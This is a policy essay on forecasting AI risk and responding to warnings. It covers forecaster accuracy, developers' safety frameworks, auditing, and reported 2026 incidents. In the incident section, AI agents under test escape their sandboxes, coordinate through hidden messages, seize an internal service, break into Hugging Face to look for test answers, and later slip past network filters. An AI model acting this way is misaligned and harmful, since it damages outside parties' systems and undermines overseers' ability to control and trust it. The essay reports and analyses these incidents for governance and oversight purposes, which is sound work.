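In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about long-run threats to humanity, along with some questions that would resolve sooner. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the first 38 of these shorter-term questions. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent,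 and experts 24.6 per cent. The same forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not simply cautious about new technology.

Forecasters who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people, most of whom expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2040.

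| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of a human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
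| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. So even people unusually alarmed about AI underestimated a dangerous ability. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

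Some forecasts are almost out of date before they are published. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. When the Forecasting Research Institute's panel began its eighth survey on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80 per cent reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model from the developer Anthropic with a horizon of 3.1 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). More than four-fifths of the growth that experts expected by December had happened in under three weeks.

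*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of AI progress in 2025. The AI Futures Project found that measurable progress that year ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the first superhuman programmer would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in early 2028 rather than March 2027. This estimate is rough because the scenario assumes that AI will speed up its own development.

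The group also graded its own forecasts, and the result depends on how it chose to score them. On the blog Second Thoughts, a member explained that one very low grade, for how much AI speeds up research, came mostly from the group revising its estimate of how large the speed-up had been all along. Revenue was ahead of the scenario. The overall grade therefore combines slower progress with a correction to the starting point, and readers need the separate grades to distinguish the two.

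### Forecasts that may never resolve

A good record of forecasting AI capabilities doesn't show that someone is right about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and how worried they were about long-term risk.

Waiting for outcomes won't soon settle which forecasts of AI risk are right, for the same reason that fifty peaceful years could not settle Anna and Ben's dispute about invasion. The panel's median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 per cent if progress is slow and 1 per cent if it is rapid. If two people disagree by that much, reaching the end of 2030 without a catastrophe will barely favour the lower figure.

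In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compare AI risk modeling with flood insurance, where actuaries can check a model against flood records. For AI, they suggest testing parts of a model instead. Researchers can't observe a thousand catastrophic cyberattacks, but they can measure whether AI helps a novice complete one step of an attack. They can also vary each uncertain input to see whether the conclusion still holds.

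A risk model can give a misleading total even when the estimates for each step are well tested. Many risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent, but an AI model that writes good malware is probably also good at hiding it. If two steps each succeed half the time, the attack succeeds 25 per cent of the time if they are independent and 50 per cent if they always succeed or fail together. Risk models also cover only the scenarios that somebody thought of, so Jackson and colleagues expect many of these models to give lower bounds on the risk.

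The panel usefully asked for separate estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 under slow and rapid progress, which were 2 per cent and 10 per cent. Leaving aside the scenario in between, a minister who thinks rapid progress has a 20 per cent chance should put the overall risk at 3.6 per cent (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2). If she raises that chance to 50 per cent after seeing new models, the risk rises to 6 per cent. By 2030 she will know much more about how fast AI has progressed, but she will probably still have to take the two risk estimates on trust.

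### Errors corrected in public

In its first panel report, the institute mistakenly wrote that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what share of panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of the progress made. An expert who saw only a 10 per cent chance of rapid progress could also have answered 23 per cent, if she expected 85 per cent of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happened and 16 per cent to do so if it didn't (0.1 × 85 + 0.9 × 16 ≈ 23). After readers pointed out the mistake on an online forum in November 2025, the institute corrected both the report and its announcement. The critics thanked it publicly, though one still considered the result unreliable because some panellists had probably misread the question too.

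In March 2026, METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which described a correction that lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR had estimated in January that time horizons were doubling every 89 days, and at that rate a 20 per cent cut amounts to about a month of progress. The correction mattered for comparing two models but hardly changed the broader trend. METR doesn't seem to have lost its specialist users as a result, since the institute's panel was forecasting METR's results again the following month.

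The public response to AI Futures' new dates was more confused. Newspapers reported in early 2026 that the group had delayed its forecast, and The Guardian's headline referred to AI's "possible destruction of humanity". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project replied that these articles contained substantial errors. The articles had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median from the new one, and had attributed Eli Lifland's dates to his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027.

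A forecaster might give superhuman programmers a 25 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 20 per cent in 2028, 15 per cent in 2029 and 40 per cent later. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029. A journalist who compares the two will report a two-year delay even if the forecaster has not changed her mind. The *AI 2027* group accepted part of the blame for this kind of confusion because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, but the website put this in a footnote. People were also likely to remember 2027 because it was in the scenario's title.

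The group had moved its dates later before those articles appeared, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier ones. The group has also committed to regular updates, which should make each change look less like a retreat.

Summaries can mislead even when the full report is sound. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that the institute's blog post about when AI would overtake superforecasters gave a different account from the full report. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but anyone can check its claim by comparing the post with the report.

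None of these cases can show how admitting an error affects the public, and no published experiment seems to have tested this with AI forecasters. Experiments on AI warnings have studied other questions. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed more than 10,000 people different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe, but people remained just as concerned about present harms. The experiments on scientists' admissions give some reason for optimism, but a professor with a failed study is very different from a group that has warned of human extinction. Researchers could adapt McMahon and Rholes's central bank experiment, using an old AI forecast and a revised one.

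### Companies that assess their own models

Frontier developers have the best access to their models and the most to gain from what others believe about them. Some critics accuse developers of hype, since warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Others accuse them of playing down risks. In the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies had important information about risks and only weak obligations to share it with governments.

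Both criticisms can be right because they concern different claims. A company that is raising money has a reason to exaggerate what its model can do, and one that wants to release the model has a reason to exaggerate how well its safeguards work. Outsiders should therefore check the two claims separately.

Some evidence goes against the simplest version of the second criticism. Many forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on the hacking test because the scores would lead to scrutiny. Companies reported them anyway, which is one reason the forecasts were too low. But one published test is weak evidence about the results that companies withhold.

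Even an honest company can misjudge a model's risk. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The precaution was sensible, but "cannot rule out" could mean a 1 per cent chance or a 60 per cent chance. A company should give its estimate as a number and say what further test results would change it.

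Independent forecasters have interests too. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, although Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the analysis. Many of the experts surveyed also co-wrote the paper.

### Outside evaluators and auditors

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing this, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Such evaluators could examine unreleased models and see which tests a company ran but left out of its report.

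AI evaluators could also come to depend on the people they are supposed to check. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant. AI evaluators would need similar rotation, and a contract that lets them publish unwelcome findings without the company's approval. The company could ask them to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it shouldn't control their conclusions.

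An external auditor checks whether a company's statements are true. Six companies signed an agreement with the White House in September that provides for external auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026).

The way auditors are paid can matter more than their expertise. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. An AI model's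 abilities are harder to measure than pollution, but governments could collect a fee from every frontier developer and use it to pay auditors the governments choose.

### A climate panel for AI

Auditors can check individual companies, but governments also need a shared view of the whole field. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, both technology executives, proposed an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments. The team behind the *International AI Safety Report* now does part of this work, as does the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity.

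Critics object that consensus bodies bend to political pressure. Government delegates approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line. In 2014 Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead one of the chapters, complained that delegates had removed most of the summary's section on international cooperation because the text did not suit their negotiating positions. Delegates did not change the full chapters, but few ministers read them. However, a government that has approved every line can't easily dismiss the summary later.

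The AI report gives its authors more freedom. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave only technical feedback. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the text. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed drafts. The authors could protect themselves from suspicion by publishing every reviewer's comments and their own replies, as the IPCC does.

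Political independence doesn't prevent vagueness, though. The report calls it plausible that progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Nobody could object to that sentence, and no outcome could prove it wrong. The report could include the full range of its advisers' probability estimates, which would be more useful than wording everybody can accept. Governments that disagree could print their objections beside the findings, as the State Department did on Iraq.

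### A specification, applied to one forecast

The panel's forecast of a major AI-driven harm event is one of the better forecasts to build on, because it has a threshold and part of it could resolve within a few years. The table compares it with what a credible forecast of AI risk should contain.

| Requirement | What the panel's forecast provides | What a government should ask for |
|---|---|---|
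| An event that an outsider could judge | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | A test for "AI-driven", such as whether the harm would have happened without AI, and a named judge |
| A number and the disagreement behind it | Medians of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public | The share of experts below 20% and above 90% |
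| Who answered, and what they stand to gain | Separate results for each group | Separate results for people whom AI companies pay |
| A record on similar questions | The institute has published its forecasters' past errors on AI progress | The record beside the new forecast |
| Early dates on which it could look wrong | If the event happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and 50% by 2035 | Yearly forecasts of smaller events, such as AI-assisted attacks that cost $1 billion |
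| A history of revisions | The panel has already repeated one of its earlier questions | The same question every year, with old answers and reasons for any change |

Combining the panel's medians gives a chance of such an event of roughly 16 per cent by 2031 and 31 per cent by 2035. If none has happened by the end of 2031, the chance of one by 2050 should fall from 62 per cent to about 55 (0.465/0.845), provided nothing else has changed. The institute could publish that figure now. If its panel still said 62 per cent in 2032, the institute would have to explain what new evidence had raised the estimate.

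## How to act on warnings about AI

Even with a credible forecast of AI risk, people still have to decide what to do when a dangerous sign appears. Frontier developers have tried to decide part of this in advance by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in an AI model at which its developer has said it will apply stated safeguards. A capability threshold resembles the small country's 5 per cent trigger for moving its aircraft, except that the developer chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its own model has crossed it.

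### How the thresholds work

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), using its thresholds for cyberattacks, with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Critical": without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or it can carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | "Critical capability level": the minimum ability a model needs to open a path to severe harm |
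| Earlier level | "High": the model removes bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks today | An alert threshold, which should go off before the model reaches the critical level |
| Promised response | At High, safeguards before release. At Critical, safeguards during development too, and a halt until the company has specified them | Staff assess how close the model is and draw up a response plan |
| Who decides | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group and under the oversight of a board committee | Internal governance bodies |

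A developer needs an alert level below the point of danger because it tests only periodically and needs time to build safeguards. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and scores rise by 5 points a month. The developer tests every three months and needs two months to build safeguards. A model just below the alert level at one test could gain 15 points before the next, and another 10 while the developer builds safeguards. The alert level should therefore be 55. If scores rise by 10 points a month instead, the alert level should be 30.

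Google DeepMind says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress speeds up. It may also update a threshold after a model reaches it, if the model is still far from the critical level. Updating thresholds this way is reasonable, but it also lets a company dismiss an inconvenient warning, so the company should publish its reasons each time. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk criticises the company for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

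Most AI developers' safety frameworks don't firmly commit them to act on warnings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The scores measure written commitments, not conduct. For important steps such as a pause, most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which leave them free to do nothing, so governments can't plan around these commitments.

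### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On the night of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

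Further tests removed the doubt. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September the company designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

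The threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development, tighten its controls and limit access. But the company announced on the same day that the model was dangerous enough to need exceptional safeguards and that its safeguards were good enough. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had promised a halt until it specified safeguards for a Critical model, but it had not described what those safeguards would have to achieve. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had argued that the framework wasn't much of a commitment because it did not state how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

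In tests where people tried to trick OpenAI's Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI has other defences, including automated filters and closer checks on suspicious accounts, so the real risk should be lower. Outsiders could judge the result better if, before running the test, OpenAI had published the refusal rate it required.

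### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' dangerous abilities. It dropped that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety goals and regular reports on risk.

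Anthropic argued that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. It also argued that tests often can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that companies need help from governments to build some of the strongest safeguards. Chris Painter of METR worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

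Whether Anthropic's main argument holds depends on what rivals do. Suppose a model adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe if Anthropic develops it, and 3 points if a less careful company develops it instead. A pause then reduces the risk only if the chance that the other company develops the model is below one in three. Nobody knows that chance, and a company that would lose money by pausing has a reason to overestimate it.

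Competitors' behaviour also affects companies' commitments. AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can already do when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry, since each company can cite another as justification.

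The wording of a pledge was a poor guide to what the two companies did that summer. Anthropic had given up its promise to halt, but it stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI still had such a promise, but continued some of Astra's training under stricter rules. A written pledge is still worth having because employees and journalists can hold a company to it.

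### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves. They escaped their isolated test computers and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, mainly to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company had never intended to release.

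Most of the table comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The date Hugging Face cut off access comes from Dubach, a blogger who summarised Hugging Face's own account.

| Date | What happened | Days before or after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission | −46 |
| 27 June | After a security alert, staff on call traced the activity to a test but advised that they did not need to stop it | −14 |
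| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service | −6 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests after repairs | −4 |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off their access | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible | 5 |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI made the connection, told Hugging Face and stopped the tests | 9 |
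| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | 10 |

On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI told the victim on the day it made the connection and the public a day later. Nearly all of the delay came earlier. Eight days passed between the break-in and the alert that led to the discovery, and 55 days between the first sign in May and the decision to stop the tests.

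Agents got past their limits in other cases too.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company disclosed it | Delay | Change of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July | 10 days from the break-in | OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July, after 9 days |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during misconfigured tests | From April | 30 July | At least 91 days from the earliest | Anthropic reported its pause on 31 August |
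| An OpenAI agent in training gets past a network filter and contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | At most 5 days | OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused much more widely |

The Anthropic dates come from the company's post and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The September dates come from the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Such different delays are hard to compare because a company that looks harder for incidents may find older ones and seem slower.

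### Grading the warning before the Hugging Face attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. Ikani's three dimensions help distinguish these failures.

The analysis deserves the middle grade, between success and failure. By 27 June, staff knew that agents were exchanging messages through an internal service and using it to reach other parts of the network, but they did not see that this could endanger anyone outside the company.

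The process failed significantly. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or how closely the agents were cooperating, although a team had seen part of this in May.

On the political dimension I would be tempted by a harsher grade if leaders had received the whole warning.

 They never did, so the middle grade seems fair. They repaired the service within two days, but they also let the tests resume.

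These grades rely on a reconstruction that OpenAI made after it knew the outcome. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts proved harmless. But stopping would have been cheap. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the attack. If a one-day halt to investigate cost $50,000, then even at the lower estimate the cost-loss rule would favour a halt that had more than about a 1.25 per cent chance of preventing the attack.

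The same company took less than a day to publish its finding about Astra in August. Staff were testing for an ability they had defined in advance, and a group already had the job of judging the result. By then everyone was also on alert because of Hugging Face, so the threshold wasn't the only reason for the speed.

### Pauses and a shelved release

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that companies should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable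 safety standards rather than set a fixed delay. The article also reports the recent departures of several senior safety staff.

The pause gave engineers time to fix specific faults. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning during training and tests that involve tools. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If staff who receive one of the most serious alerts can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the activity, whereas the Challenger engineers were expected to prove that the launch was unsafe.

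On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, another agent got past OpenAI's network controls despite the repairs. The company stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. A measurable condition would be better, such as an outside team trying to escape for a month without success, because people tend to become more confident when a delay becomes expensive.

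OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a stronger response than the August pause, because the company gave up a product before the model had harmed anyone. But outsiders can't tell how bad the results were or what would lead the company to release the model.

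### The case that the alarm is overstated

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They favour making society more resilient over drastically restricting AI development, which could itself do harm.

Some facts about the Hugging Face attack support a calmer view. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that are included in the versions its customers use. In later tests, the instructions and software used in ChatGPT made models more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems.

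Precautions are also expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers. If an investigation like the one in July were the only cost of an attack, monitoring would have to prevent between 1.3 and 5 attacks for every $100 million of computing to pay for itself. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

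Safeguards can even hinder defenders. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that when Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate the attack with commercial AI models, the models' filters could not distinguish them from attackers. The staff instead used a Chinese model on their own computers.

The attack was more dangerous than its outcome suggests. The agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's working systems, and the harm was limited partly because they were looking for test answers. An attacker with the same access could have had a worse aim. Critics are right that alarms have drawbacks, which are a good reason to prefer brief, reversible pauses to long ones and to give defenders faster access to capable models.

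### Where the comparison with intelligence breaks down

A frontier developer can respond to a warning about its own model within minutes, because it can switch the model off. It doesn't have to persuade a minister first, as an intelligence service does when it warns about an army that somebody else controls. But the developer also built the model and sells it, so it has to accept evidence against its own product. In June, the people who saw the alert worked for the company whose tests they would have had to stop.

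Warnings about AI also leave less time to act. American officials had months to prepare for the invasion of Ukraine, while OpenAI's agents found usable Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and broke in the next day. A warning that must pass through several levels of management will often arrive too late, so the person on duty needs the authority to stop a test.

Developers can make up for the missing base rates by putting a model in the same situation repeatedly, which intelligence services can't do. OpenAI built simulated tests from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra never did.

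A result of zero does not rule out attempts in wider use. If OpenAI ran 100 such tests and Astra's true rate were 3 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no attempts (0.97¹⁰⁰). Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 100 attempts in a million runs. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test.

Different testers can also reach different conclusions about the same model. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber filters off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra looked safer than the older model in OpenAI's test and more dangerous in the institute's. Governments should therefore ask for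 several different tests, not only more repetitions of one.

### What governments can require

| Arrangement | What it provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Since August 2026 the European Commission can demand information, evaluate models, restrict them and impose fines. Companies that sign the code promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days | The duties centre on models sold in the EU |
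| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Fines of at most $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary, with no legal force |
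| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | A way for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents | Works only if both choose to use it |

In May OpenAI (2026) published a document that matches its practices to the Californian law and the European code. But these rules would have done little to speed up the response to the Hugging Face attack. The time limit for reporting usually starts when a company learns of an incident, and OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of learning about it. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so the law may not have covered the attack. The law's maximum fine for one violation is a quarter of the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing for its investigation.

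Requiring companies to report near misses would help more. If OpenAI had been required to report the warning signs of late May to an outside body, someone with no stake in the tests could have asked why they were continuing. American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976, with some protection from penalties. A similar scheme could make AI companies less afraid to report. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

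The US–China channel could matter most if an AI agent from one country attacks systems in the other and the attack looks like a military operation. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments had agreed to talks. But China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, so the channel may go unused in a crisis. The two governments should agree on who will answer calls, how quickly, and what information they will exchange about an agent that neither side can yet identify.

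### A weekly council on AI risks

In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led the American cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes that the federal government convene an AI risks council every week. Technical leaders from AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new abilities. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation is and what to do if it were true. They would send their classified assessment to one White House official, who could order more government tests, convene an emergency response and take the gravest risks to the president.

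The best part of the proposal is that one named person would have to decide what happens next. In the DNC case, warnings passed between people who each had little authority to act. In October 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Clayton could fill the role Easterly describes if the job includes the power to order tests.

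The council would depend on companies to bring it the right warning signs. OpenAI's staff did not think the alert of 27 June justified stopping a test, so the company would probably not have mentioned it to the White House. The attack lasted from a Saturday to a Monday, so it could have started and ended between weekly meetings. Easterly thinks the council needs no new law, but without one a company could withhold embarrassing information.

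If a group describes the most dangerous plausible scenario every week, officials may learn to discount its warnings, as readers discounted those of Israel's devil's advocate unit. The council could reduce this problem by giving each scenario a probability and a date, later publishing how accurate its forecasts were, and telling the White House that a danger has receded as promptly as it reports a new one.

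### Preparing without a forecast

Governments can also prepare for an AI crisis without agreeing on how likely it is. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) start from what a government would need to be able to do. They consider four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI-assisted biological attacks, and the use of AI to concentrate power. They divide each kind into eight scenarios by varying three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. For each scenario, they ask whether a government capability, such as stopping a deployed model, would help, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it.

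In a pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, mobilising institutions and acting with other countries were useful under almost every set of priorities. When they counted only capabilities that would decisively change the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while the figure for containing a deployed model rose to 32 per cent. A government therefore needs to be able to contain a deployed model as well as mobilise institutions. In some scenarios about loss of control, 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated had no substitute. If each of the 12 worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all 12 would work only 28 per cent of the time (0.9¹²).

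These results are illustrative, because the team did the ratings itself and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, rating each at most twice. But the approach suits a danger whose probability experts dispute so widely, because it can show a minister what is missing even if she doubts every forecast.

The small country could turn it into a short plan:

| Sign | Agreed action | Who orders it | Deadline |
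|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches a system outside its test | Stop the run and preserve the records | The company's engineer on duty | 30 minutes |
| The agent may have affected someone else's system | Tell the owner and the government | The company's head of security | 24 hours |
| Other developers may have the same weakness | Warn them confidentially | The government's AI safety body | 72 hours |
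| A model reaches an alert level | Outside evaluators repeat the tests before training expands | The company's board committee | Before the next large run |

The minister should rehearse the plan with the companies. The exercise should begin with an ambiguous alert like the one on 27 June, not with the attack, so that the minister and the companies practise recognising the danger. Nobody practised this in Exercise Cygnus.
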